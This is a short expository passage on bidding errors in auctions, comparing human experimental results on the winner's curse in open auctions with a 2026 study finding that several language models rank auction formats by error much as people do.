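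Experiments support the general prediction that people do better in open auctions, although Levin, Kagel and Richard found the winner's curse there too. The advantage may not come entirely from better inference about rivals, because Li (2017) found that people bid more sensibly in an open auction even when they knew exactly what the object was worth to them. With only two bidders, the rival's exit ends the auction, so the winner sees it too late to change their bid. Bidders still have to work out what it would mean if the rival dropped out now, but they can consider one price at a time.

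Some language models have difficulty with the same auction formats as people. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that ranking the formats by error gave a similar order for people and three older models. They did not find a similar order for a reasoning model that made almost no errors when it knew the object's value to itself, or for a small model that made large errors.
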